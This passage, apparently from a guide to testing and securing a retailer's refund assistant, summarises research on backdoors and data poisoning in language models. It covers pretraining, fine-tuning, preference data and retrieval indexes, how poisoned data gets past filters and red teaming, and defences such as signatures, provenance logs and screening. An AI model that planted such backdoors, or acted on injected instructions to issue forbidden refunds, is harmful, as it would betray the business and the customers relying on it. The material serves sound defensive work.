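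Regular replacement, or rotation, does the same for the rest of the suite. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) automates this by running existing attack algorithms against a few models and selecting the most effective prompts. Rerunning the method produces a new set with little human effort. The prompts also worked on 13 models that weren't used to create them. This is good evidence that new general jailbreaks are easy to produce, but not that the method would find new ways around a particular shop's refund rules.

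Some cases become stale. If the retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, a test that expects a refund on day 20 is wrong. The owner should correct or retire it, with a written reason. Song allows this but forbids dropping a failing case just so that a release can pass. A case that has passed for a year isn't stale, because the fault could return, but it can move from the small set to the nightly one.

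#### The cases enter training data

A model may also learn the tests. This could happen to the retailer, which fine-tunes on support chats every month, if its test conversations end up among those chats. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used attack detector, got a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data. The researchers interpret this as memorisation and call for separate, audited test sets. A perfect score could also mean that the test was easy, so a better check for memorisation is to compare the score with results on unseen examples.

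Keeping the tests private solves only part of the problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which information about a test can inflate a score, and argue that a private test set prevents only the first:

- The test itself is in the training data.
- The material behind the test is there, such as a public forum thread from which the red team took the attack.
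- The model learned the outcome after someone wrote the test, which matters mostly for forecasting questions.
- The training data contains so many similar tests that the model recognises the pattern.
- The model finds the answer while taking the test.

The last could happen to the retailer by accident if someone saves the suite on the company wiki and the retrieval index includes the wiki. The assistant could then retrieve a test together with its expected result.

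Searching the training data for copies of the tests isn't fully reliable either. Angulo and colleagues cite work in which rephrased test items got past filters that look for matching text, and training on them raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level on the test. They suggest checking for contamination by changing names, numbers and irrelevant details in the test items, then comparing scores on the original and altered versions. A gap larger than chance is evidence of contamination but not proof. Their five types classify the problem but don't show how common each one is.

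As another precaution, the retailer puts the same long random string, called a marker string, in every test file and searches each month's training data for it before fine-tuning. This catches whole files copied by mistake but misses a conversation copied without the string, so the retailer should also exclude all of its test accounts' chats from the training data. An outside company that trains models can also search for the string, but only if it knows about the string and chooses to look.

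### Protecting the suite

The suite needs tighter access controls than the rest of the test code because it contains attacks that have worked on the retailer's assistant, and some may still work on the live version. It may also contain customers' messages and text that nobody should come across by accident.

Developers need to read the open cases, but only the test lead and the program that runs the tests need access to the held-out ones. Developers can get the held-out results by group, such as "3 of 40 review attacks succeeded", without seeing the wording of the cases. Unfixed attacks should stay with the people working on them. Storing offensive or dangerous text in separate encrypted files, with a warning, keeps it out of ordinary searches.

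If a case comes from a real conversation, someone should replace the names, addresses and order numbers with invented ones before saving it. Song has experts in the business remove sensitive details and then check that the data still has the gaps and contradictions of the original. If the attack worked because an order had no delivery date, a replacement order that has one would ruin the test.

Logs from test runs need the same care. Maiorano's *LLM Readiness Harness* records a hash of each ticket number (a short code computed from it) instead of the number, and allows teams to remove customers' text. For an eight-digit order number, a random replacement is safer than hashing alone, because anyone who knows the hashing method can compute the codes for all 100 million possibilities and find the match.

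A vendor that grades answers receives every case it grades, and a company that hosts the model receives every prompt. Before sending anything, the retailer should find out how long the vendor keeps the text, who can read it, and whether the vendor trains on it. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* lists governance among the things to assess. A cautious rule would be to share open cases that use invented customer data, and to keep held-out cases and unfixed attacks in-house unless the contract bans training on them and sets a date for deleting them.

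### Comparing scores after the suite changes

Every new case changes what the score means. Suppose the previous release failed 6 of 200 attack cases, or 3%. The team then adds 40 difficult cases, and the new release fails 16 of 240, or 6.7%. It looks like a serious regression until someone runs the previous release on the new suite:

| | Original 200 cases | 40 new cases | All 240 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
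| Previous release | 6 failures | 14 failures | 20 failures (8.3%) |
| New release | 5 failures | 11 failures | 16 failures (6.7%) |

The new release did slightly better on both parts, and the apparent regression came entirely from the harder cases. Under Song's rule, revised cases form a new version of the dataset, and the team runs both the old and new releases on it.

In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, the marketing assistant's task success rate fell as the test suite grew. Maiorano attributes the decline to harder tests, which is plausible, but an assistant that was slowly getting worse could produce the same trend. Running an early release on all 133 scenarios would help distinguish the two explanations.

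A new grader causes the same problem, because a stricter one will mark more of the same answers as failures. If only the grader has changed, the team can regrade the previous release's saved answers with the new one and doesn't have to run that release again.

The team needs a copy of the previous release to rerun it. The retailer can keep its open-weight model, but hosts often schedule old models for withdrawal, as Ma and colleagues note. If the old model is gone, the team can still compare the two releases on unchanged test cases by scoring the old release's saved answers and the new release's answers with the same grader. The team therefore has to number each version of the test suite and the grader, and save both version numbers with every score.

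## How much poisoned data does it take to compromise a model or a retrieval index?

An attacker often needs very little data to poison what an assistant learns from or reads. In published experiments, 250 documents were enough to give models a simple backdoor during pretraining, the initial training on text collected mostly from the web. A few dozen examples were enough during fine-tuning, and a single document could often change a retrieval system's answer to a question.

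The retailer's assistant has four points of entry:

| Point of entry | Who could plant text there | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages collected for pretraining | Anyone who can edit or comment on a public page | When the retailer adopts a base model trained on those pages |
| Fine-tuning data | A data supplier, a contractor, or a customer who chats with support | After the next monthly fine-tuning |
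| Customer ratings that decide which chats the model learns from | Anyone with an account | After the next monthly fine-tuning |
| Documents in the retrieval index | Staff, suppliers and people who write reviews | As soon as the application indexes the document |

### Poisoning during pretraining

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption they would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch.

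The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained every version three times with different random seeds.

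The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, or about one token in 620,000. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. Clean text also almost never contains the trigger, so training on it may do little to weaken the response.

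A second experiment used a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned samples had been distributed, but the researchers tested too few arrangements to find a rule.

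These results have limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. The 72 models also received no post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When the researchers gave the poisoned Pythia model a small version of this training, using examples that directly contradicted the backdoor, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero.

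#### Is 250 documents always enough?

A more complicated backdoor seems to need far more. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command. In the largest model, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the results depended heavily on the trigger:

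- When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts.
- When the trigger was a rare string hidden in material that the agent read, the figure was 10.5%.

The success rates per attempt are lower. A 0.1% share also meant roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that worked for gibberish, the rare-string backdoor succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts. The two experiments differ in the behaviour, the models and the later training, and it isn't clear which difference matters most.

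The evidence on model size is also mixed. With the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest of the three models to 92.7% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. After clean instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. The models had at most 1.3 billion parameters. The planted preference also had no trigger, which may have made it easier for later training to weaken.

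An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything probably needs to poison a certain share of the data and so, unlike Souly and colleagues' attacker, would have to plant more text as datasets grow. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that poisoning raised a model's perplexity on clean text by a relative amount of roughly C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained.

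### How an attacker gets text into a web dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to alter web data after someone selects a page and before a model trains on it.

In split-view poisoning, the attacker exploits a dataset that is a list of web addresses, since the pages can change while the list stays the same. If a listed website's domain registration expires, the attacker can buy the domain and put up different text. Anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version.

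In frontrunning, the attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot. Wikipedia's official snapshots went through articles in a documented order, so an attacker could predict when each page would be copied. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer reversed it soon afterwards. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this research that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

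No retest of either attack appears to have been published, so it is uncertain how well they work in 2026. Split-view poisoning is still plausible where a team downloads pages from an old list of URLs without checking them against hashes. It doesn't work on a dataset that supplies the stored text itself. Frontrunning depends on snapshots being taken at predictable times and on nobody removing the bad edits before the dataset is released.

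Graf and colleagues studied a third way in, which is posting comments on other people's websites. They estimated the chance that a planted comment would reach a training dataset by multiplying three figures:

- 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages had comments.
- 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5% of the remaining pages survived the filters that dataset builders use.

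The result is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000. That is a lot by hand but feasible with automated posting. The researchers simulated the comments rather than posting them, to avoid harming real sites. Their 3.4% figure is based on pages that show comments, but some of those sites would block an automated account or delete its comments, so the true chance could be much lower.

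The retailer has no control over any of this because it downloads a finished model. It can only choose a developer it trusts and test what it receives.

### Purchased and contributed fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and the retailer builds its own from a few thousand support chats. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They varied the total dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. A formula that they fitted to the results shows how little the dataset's size mattered:

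success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For 30 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit about as well, so these figures are illustrations and not predictions for another model.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The language-switching backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. In datasets of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the model's weights, cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

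Further fine-tuning on clean data can remove such a backdoor, but it may take a long time. In the Llama experiments, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 clean examples. A retailer that kept training the same model on 3,000 new chats a month would need almost three years to get there. Examples that directly contradict the backdoor work much faster. About 100 of them brought the GPT-3.5 backdoor's success rate below 30%, but the retailer could write such examples only if it knew what the backdoor did.

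#### Can a customer poison the support chats?

In these experiments, the attacker wrote both the request and the harmful answer. A dishonest data supplier or contractor could do the same, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning through the web. A customer writes only one side of a support chat, so to plant a backdoor that approves forbidden refunds, the customer would also need a support worker or the assistant to write the wrong response many times.

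Some attacks need less control. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies contributors who try to make a model reveal other people's training data. With 50 poisoned examples, these attackers could recover 8.84% of other contributors' questions almost word for word from one model, up from 2.38%. The paper also describes a more restricted attacker, who writes only the user's messages while the company's own chatbot writes the answers. The datasets contained maths and coding problems, so the rates may not apply to support chats, but the retailer is clearly at risk because its chats contain customers' names and orders. The attacker also wouldn't need anyone to approve a refund.

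Attackers can also compromise fine-tuning without poisoning the data. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list direct changes to the weights, malicious adapters (small add-on files that modify a model) and the misuse of fine-tuning services. When they reran published attacks under the same conditions, the results varied greatly between models. A backdoor that reportedly spread almost perfectly from one language to another in larger models failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so if a retailer sees more successful jailbreaks after retraining, poisoned data isn't necessarily the cause.

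### User feedback reused for training

Developers often train a model on preferences after fine-tuning it. People compare two answers, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If the comparisons come from users, an attacker can mark a bad answer as better.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning and preference training separately and together. Poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples of refusals in the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data then reduced its success rate almost to zero.

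The backdoor survived when both the fine-tuning data and the preference data were poisoned. On one small model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) and at most 1% of the preference pairs gave nearly 100% success. Poisoning only the preferences took 2% to reach 100%. With a different training method, in which a second model learns the preferences and scores the answers, poisoning 5% of the preferences did little alone but worked when combined with poisoned fine-tuning data. A team that tests each dataset separately could therefore find both harmless and still end up with a backdoored model.

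Hu and colleagues found that clean preference training left their backdoor almost unchanged, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because preference training about harmful requests trains a model to make the refusals that Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor bypassed, but doesn't train it to reject a strange command. If so, the retailer can't rely on ordinary support chats to remove a backdoor from the base model, because those chats may never involve the behaviour that the backdoor changes.

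The retailer uses ratings more simply, by training on the chats that customers rated highly. A low rating would normally keep a suspicious chat out of the dataset, but an attacker with 30 accounts could supply the chats and rate them highly too.

### Documents added to a retrieval index

Poisoning a retrieval index requires no model training. A planted document succeeds only if the search retrieves it for a relevant question and the model bases its answer on the false claim rather than on the correct information in other documents.

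*PoisonedRAG* (2024) provided early evidence for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system adds retrieved passages to a model's input. With five planted texts per target question among 2,681,468 clean texts, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. The size of the collection offers little protection because the model receives only the few passages that the search returns. If the attacker wrote all of them, the model has no correct passage to compare them with.

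Later studies limit the attacker to one text per question, as *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) did. *DenialRAG* (2026) argues that this limit is more realistic because an attacker might be able to edit one public paragraph or internal article but not several coordinated documents.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested four systems that used the same language model, with one planted document per question, 921 questions and about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. The attack succeeded 81.9% of the time against the simplest system, which retrieves ten passages and answers in one step, and 24.4% of the time against the most resistant, which works through a larger body of text on the topic piece by piece. Both systems answered about 92% of questions correctly without the planted document, so the gap in attack success comes from how they handle conflicting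 sources.

This is a single-author preprint, and a language model did the grading. Korn also kept only questions for which the search normally finds a correct passage. The attacker didn't adapt to each system, and one who did might narrow the gap.

An attack's success rate also depends on the size of the test index. The main test in *ToxicRAG* (2026) drew on the same collection of 2.68 million texts but indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages for 100 questions, so a planted text competed with few others for retrieval. The test is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a large encyclopedia, though perhaps a fair one for a retailer with a few hundred help articles.

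The retailer may be more vulnerable than these experiments suggest. A model probably learned many of Wikipedia's facts in pretraining and might detect a false one, but it did not learn the retailer's return period, so the index may be its only source.

#### How this differs from indirect prompt injection

Both attacks can use the same review form or help article, but the planted text does different things.

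| | Poisoned fact | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | A help article says that customers have 90 days to return goods, when the rule is 30 | A review tells the assistant to issue a refund |
| Effect on the assistant | It gives customers the wrong return period | It follows the attacker's instruction |
| Screening for hidden instructions | Finds nothing, because there are none | May catch it |
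| A suitable test | Ask about returns and compare the answer with the written policy | Ask about the product and check for forbidden tool calls |

A false 90-day rule can cause the same financial loss. If the payment system accepts the assistant's decisions without checking them, the customer gets a refund on day 60, even though nobody instructed the model to break a rule. An outdated policy that an employee forgot to delete would have the same effect, so the test is useful even if nobody is attacking the index.

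### Laboratory results and deployed products

The success rates above all come from experiments in which researchers trained their own models, built their own indexes or, with GPT-3.5, poisoned a private copy of a commercial model. These rates do not measure how often attackers succeed against products in use.

People try to poison real training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted text. The quality classifier used to build DCLM-baseline, a public training dataset, rated 42.6% of that text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. Such text could get past a common filter, but this isn't evidence that any deployed model has learned from it.

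To confirm a case of poisoning in a product, an investigator would have to find the planted data, show that the product had learned from it or retrieved it, and show that the bad behaviour disappears without it. This is fairly easy for an index if the company logs the retrieved passages, because someone can delete the planted document and ask the question again. It is much harder for a hosted model because customers can't see its training data or retrain it. The number of confirmed cases would therefore be a poor measure of how often poisoning happens.

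### Why red teaming rarely finds a backdoor

Suppose a backdoor in the refund assistant responds to one eight-character product code made of letters and digits. There are about 2.8 trillion such codes, so if the testers put 100 different codes in each of their 10,000 messages, they would have about one chance in 2.8 million of including the right one.

Red teamers usually improve an attack by noticing that a refusal has weakened and trying something similar, but a precise backdoor gives them no such clue. When Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled the trigger, the fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally. In their pretraining experiments, similar phrases sometimes set off a new backdoor, but rarely did so after more clean training. An old backdoor may therefore be harder to find than a recent one.

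Ordinary quality tests don't reveal the poisoning either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples.

Testers are more likely to find a backdoor when its trigger occurs in normal use. The file-path backdoor worked equally well on paths that weren't in the poisoned data, so anyone testing with that company's real folder names would probably have triggered it. The retailer's testers should therefore use realistic product codes, order numbers and customer messages.

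#### Testing a suspected trigger

Red teaming becomes much more useful once someone suspects a particular trigger. Suppose the retailer finds 40 chats from new accounts in this month's training data, all mentioning the same odd product code. The testers can request refunds that the rules forbid, with and without the code, and count how often the model calls the refund tool. These are invented results for 200 attempts each:

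| Request | This month's model | Last month's model |
|---|---|---|
| With the suspected code | 58 | 2 |
| With a similar code | 3 | 2 |
| With no code | 2 | 1 |

This pattern strongly suggests that this month's training introduced a backdoor. If last month's model also responded to the code, the cause would have to be older, perhaps in the base model. If similar codes also worked, the trigger would be broader than the testers thought. To confirm the source, the retailer can retrain without the 40 chats and repeat the test.

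If the code produced no forbidden calls in 200 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would be about 1.5%. But the backdoor might require a second condition, such as a particular language, and the model could contain another backdoor with a trigger nobody suspects.

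## How is a dataset protected against poisoning?

Red teaming rarely finds a backdoor, so the retailer has to try to keep poisoned data out of training. Suppose a contractor staffs the evening support desk and sends the retailer 3,000 transcripts a month for fine-tuning. The retailer could put each batch through eight steps. (The figures for the retailer in this section are invented.)

| Step | What the retailer does | Attack it stops |
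|---|---|---|
| Source check | Confirms that the contractor sent the batch and that each chat took place | An impostor or dishonest supplier sends made-up chats |
| Quarantine | Stores the batch where no training program can read it | Bad data enters training before anyone checks it |
| Hash and signature on arrival | Records a value that identifies the exact files, and signs it | Someone alters the files after they arrive |
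| Screening | Runs automatic filters | An attacker plants crude poison, such as hundreds of copies of one chat |
| Human review | Reads a sample and everything the filters flagged | An attacker plants chats that break the shop's rules in ways the filters miss |
| Second approval | Has another employee approve the exact files | One dishonest employee, or a thief with one password, lets bad data in |
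| Log entry | Adds a signed record to a log that nobody can edit | Someone hides or backdates a change |
| Trial training run | Trains a test copy of the model and attacks it | Poison gets through the earlier steps but has an effect that tests can detect |

To check the source, the retailer can compare the transcripts with its own chat platform's records. If an employee of the contractor invents 30 conversations, they won't match any real session. The check won't catch a customer who holds a real conversation in bad faith, because that session is in the records.

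The NSA, CISA and the FBI also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free from known compromised material. This lets the retailer hold the supplier responsible, but a supplier can honestly certify poisoned data if it doesn't know about the poisoning.

The agencies advise against storing suspicious data. That makes sense for storage that training programs read from, but a rejected batch is also evidence, so the retailer may want to keep a separate, locked copy until it knows who planted the bad chats.

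### Hashes, signatures and provenance logs

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of one refund changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the retailer hashes the batch on arrival and again before training, and the hashes match, the files haven't changed.

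It helps to hash each transcript as well as the whole batch. With only one hash for the batch, the retailer would know that something in 3,000 chats had changed, but not which chat.

A hash doesn't show who made a file, and an intruder who replaces the batch can also replace the hash stored beside it. A digital signature solves both problems. The contractor keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. The contractor's software hashes the batch and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. The retailer's software uses the public key to check the signature against the batch. Without the private key, an intruder can't make a signature that passes this check.

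The retailer also has to know that the public key belongs to the contractor. The NSA, CISA and FBI encourage using a trusted certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who holds a key. They also recommend signature methods that could withstand attack by a quantum computer.

The agencies want organisations to sign the original data, and they want anyone who later revises it to sign the new version. If the retailer's screening removes 38 transcripts, the batch gets a new hash, and the employee who removed them signs the new version. The retailer keeps the old version as a separate entry.

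A provenance log records where data came from and what people did to it. This is what one entry could contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Batch | Contractor's transcripts for September |
| Arrival | 2 October, 3,000 transcripts, contractor's signature valid |
| Hash on arrival | 9f3c… |
| Changes | Removed 31 duplicates and 7 chats with forbidden refunds |
| Hash after changes | 51ab… |
| Reviewer and approver | A data engineer and the head of support |
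| Hash of the previous entry | c07e… |
| Signatures | Both employees |

An append-only log lets people add entries but not edit or delete them. Each entry commonly includes the hash of the previous one to expose tampering. If someone alters the September entry, its hash will no longer match the one recorded in the October entry. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry and sign each one with other people's keys. They could still delete the last few entries without breaking the chain, so the retailer should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the team, such as its auditor.

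The agencies say to check the database's certificate each time a training run opens it. If the check fails, they want the team to abort the training and audit the whole database. The retailer would be safest if its training program stopped automatically, because an employee with a deadline might click past a warning.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A valid signature proves that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it. It doesn't prove that the file was clean at that point.

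Suppose one of the contractor's employees holds 30 chats with an accomplice and approves a forbidden refund whenever the accomplice mentions a certain product code. The chats really took place, so they pass the source check. The contractor signs the batch without noticing the poisoning, and the retailer's hashes match at every step up to training. The model then learns from the poisoned chats even though the cryptographic checks worked correctly.

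An attacker can poison a web dataset by buying expired domains that it links to and changing their pages. NSA, CISA and FBI report that buying enough domains for this attack, called split-view poisoning, often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. If the dataset's curator published a hash of each original page, anyone who downloads the dataset can detect and discard changed pages. Hashes don't stop frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a page just before a snapshot, because the snapshot already contains the edit. The agencies recommend preventing this by taking snapshots in random order, or by freezing edits long enough for people to review them before release.

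Signatures and logs still help when a poisoned batch gets through. Once somebody notices the odd product code, the retailer can look up who supplied those chats and what else came from the same source.

### How well screening works

The retailer's most useful filter is probably a program it writes itself to check every refund in the transcripts against the refund rules and payment records. An attacker who wants to teach a model to approve forbidden refunds would normally include examples of them, and the program would catch all 30 of the dishonest employee's chats. This works only for harm that the retailer has thought of, so the retailer also needs more general filters.

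#### Filters that look for unusual examples

Furukawa and Oprea tested general filters on 5,040 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones meant to make a model reveal other contributors' data. They tried ten settings. In nine, one of three programs that detect unusual text checked the questions, the answers or both together. In the tenth, a language model judged each example's quality and safety.

Two measures describe how well a filter works. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. F1 combines them:

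F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best setting missed 61% of the poisoned examples, with a precision of 0.369, a recall of 0.388 and an F1 of 0.378. Five of the ten settings found no poisoned examples, though the paper's text says "most". The language model found about 4% of the poisoned examples.

Furukawa and Oprea set the detection programs to flag 2% of the examples because they knew that about 2% were poisoned, an advantage that a real defender wouldn't have.

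If the best filter worked equally well on a batch with 50 poisoned transcripts, it would catch about 19 and leave 31. Under the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their backdoor experiments, this would lower the attack's success rate only from 86% to 80%. The figures are only illustrative because their attack was different, but they show why removing a third of the poison may achieve very little.

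Filters that flag difficult examples can miss poisoned ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two common methods, one that flags text that is hard for a model to predict and another that flags examples that are hard for it to learn. The poisoned examples were easier than the clean ones on both measures. The second method used a model that had already trained on the poisoned examples, which probably explains why their answers were easy for it to predict. In two of three datasets, this method ranked every poisoned example as less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing the ranking would have worked for those two datasets, but a defender wouldn't know in advance whether to reverse it.

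#### Gradient-based filtering

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) achieves a much better result by examining how each example would change the model. An example's gradient describes which way to adjust the model's weights to fit that example better. For one layer, the gradient is a large grid of numbers. A standard calculation splits this grid into separate directions and measures the strength of each.

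For a clean example, most of the change lies in a few directions. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples spread it more evenly, and suggest that this is because they teach two things at once, the ordinary task and the response to the trigger. They compute this score:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) ÷ log 16

Here, p₁ to p₁₆ are the relative strengths of the 16 strongest directions and add up to 1. H is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The program flags everything that scores above a threshold. If the scores form two groups, it sets the threshold between them. Otherwise it normally uses 0.7.

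Zhao and colleagues tested the filter against four backdoors on each of four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 tests, and a model trained on the remaining data never showed the backdoor. The filter's F1 score ranged from about 70%, where nearly half of the flagged examples were clean, to 99.9%.

But all four backdoors taught the model to add the same line, which told the user to click on a malicious link. Furukawa and Oprea's poison consists of varied, ordinary questions, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test anything like it. They did test an attacker who knows about the filter and tries to disguise the examples. The filter still caught them all, but the attacker had to keep the same trigger and line. A backdoor that makes the model approve refunds could use hundreds of different polite replies, so it's uncertain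 whether the filter would detect it.

#### Rewriting the training text

A team can rewrite every training example instead of removing the suspicious ones. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) take each example, find similar ones in a trusted collection, and give them all to a language model with instructions to produce a safe version. They then fine-tune on the rewritten text. The rewriting is meant to remove both the trigger and the harmful answer.

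Rewriting the text with the trusted examples reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7% across five backdoors and four models. Without the examples, the rate was about 40%. The method also helped against poison with no trigger, which makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests in general. Rewriting the text first reduced compliance with harmful requests from 57–76% to 26–35%.

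Nearly a third of the backdoor attacks still worked. The harmful answers in these tests were also the kind that a safety-minded model might recognise. A rewriter might keep "I've issued your refund" because it looks harmless. The rewriter might also change a return date or an amount by mistake, so the retailer would have to check the new transcripts against the orders.

#### Poison that survives both

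In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack that none of 11 data defences consistently stopped. They told a language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. With Reagan as the target, the attack success rate was 96% on one model and 74% on another, but only 6% on a third.

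One defence against Draganov and colleagues' poison was a language model given a full description of the attack, and another had a different model paraphrase every answer. Their findings don't necessarily contradict Halloran and Bhatt's, because Halloran and Bhatt's poison was in the visible meaning of the text, while Draganov and colleagues' seems to be in patterns that survive paraphrasing.

By default, every example in the datasets was poisoned, and the attack depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number. A customer with a few chats probably couldn't carry out this attack, but a supplier who sells thousands of artificial support chats could. The retailer should therefore ask the supplier which model wrote the chats and what instructions it was given.

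| Method | What it assumes about the attack | What it needs and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing refunds with the rules | The poisoned chats contain forbidden refunds | Payment records and a simple program |
| Detecting unusual text | Poisoned examples look different from clean ones | Little computing, but people must review false alarms |
| Gradient-based filtering | Poison changes the model's output in a recognisable way; tested only with one fixed output | The model's weights and 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so under three minutes for 3,000; discarded about 3% of clean data on average and 11% in one dataset |
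| Rewriting | The rewriter can replace the harmful part with something safe | A trusted collection and a second model; 38.5% more total running time in one test |

These methods can't protect the retailer from a backdoor that was already in the base model. Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks from another phase. The NSA, CISA and FBI say it is currently impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, and call the task "a best-effort endeavor".

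### Human review and the second approval

Suppose 30 of the 3,000 transcripts are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 100 at random has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one poisoned transcript. Reading 300 raises this to about 96%. The reviewer also has to notice that something is wrong, and a single generous refund may look like a kind employee's decision.

Some of the time would therefore be better spent on groups of similar chats. The reviewer could read every chat in which the contractor's staff made an exception, sorted by employee and product. If thirty exceptions all mention one product code, the pattern is much easier to spot when the chats are read together. A smaller random sample is still worth reading, to catch problems that this sorting doesn't reveal.

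The second approver should come from another team and have access to the filter results and the list of removed chats. Their signature has to cover the hash of the final files, because if they only approve "the September batch" by e-mail, the first reviewer could add 30 chats afterwards. A second approval doesn't help if the two people collude or if the approver signs without looking.

### What a trial training run can reveal

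The retailer now trains a test copy of the model and runs its regression suite. Training this copy on the new batch alone, to keep anything else from affecting the result, can hide the poison.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, had a model write 5,000 lists of numbers after telling it to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every request mentioned the name Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. It still answered in English when prompts didn't mention the name.

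One proposed explanation is that a model can't learn whether the name "Michael" matters if every example mentions it. Clean examples of the same task omit the name, so the model can learn that the name makes the difference. Unrelated clean data alone didn't produce the effect.

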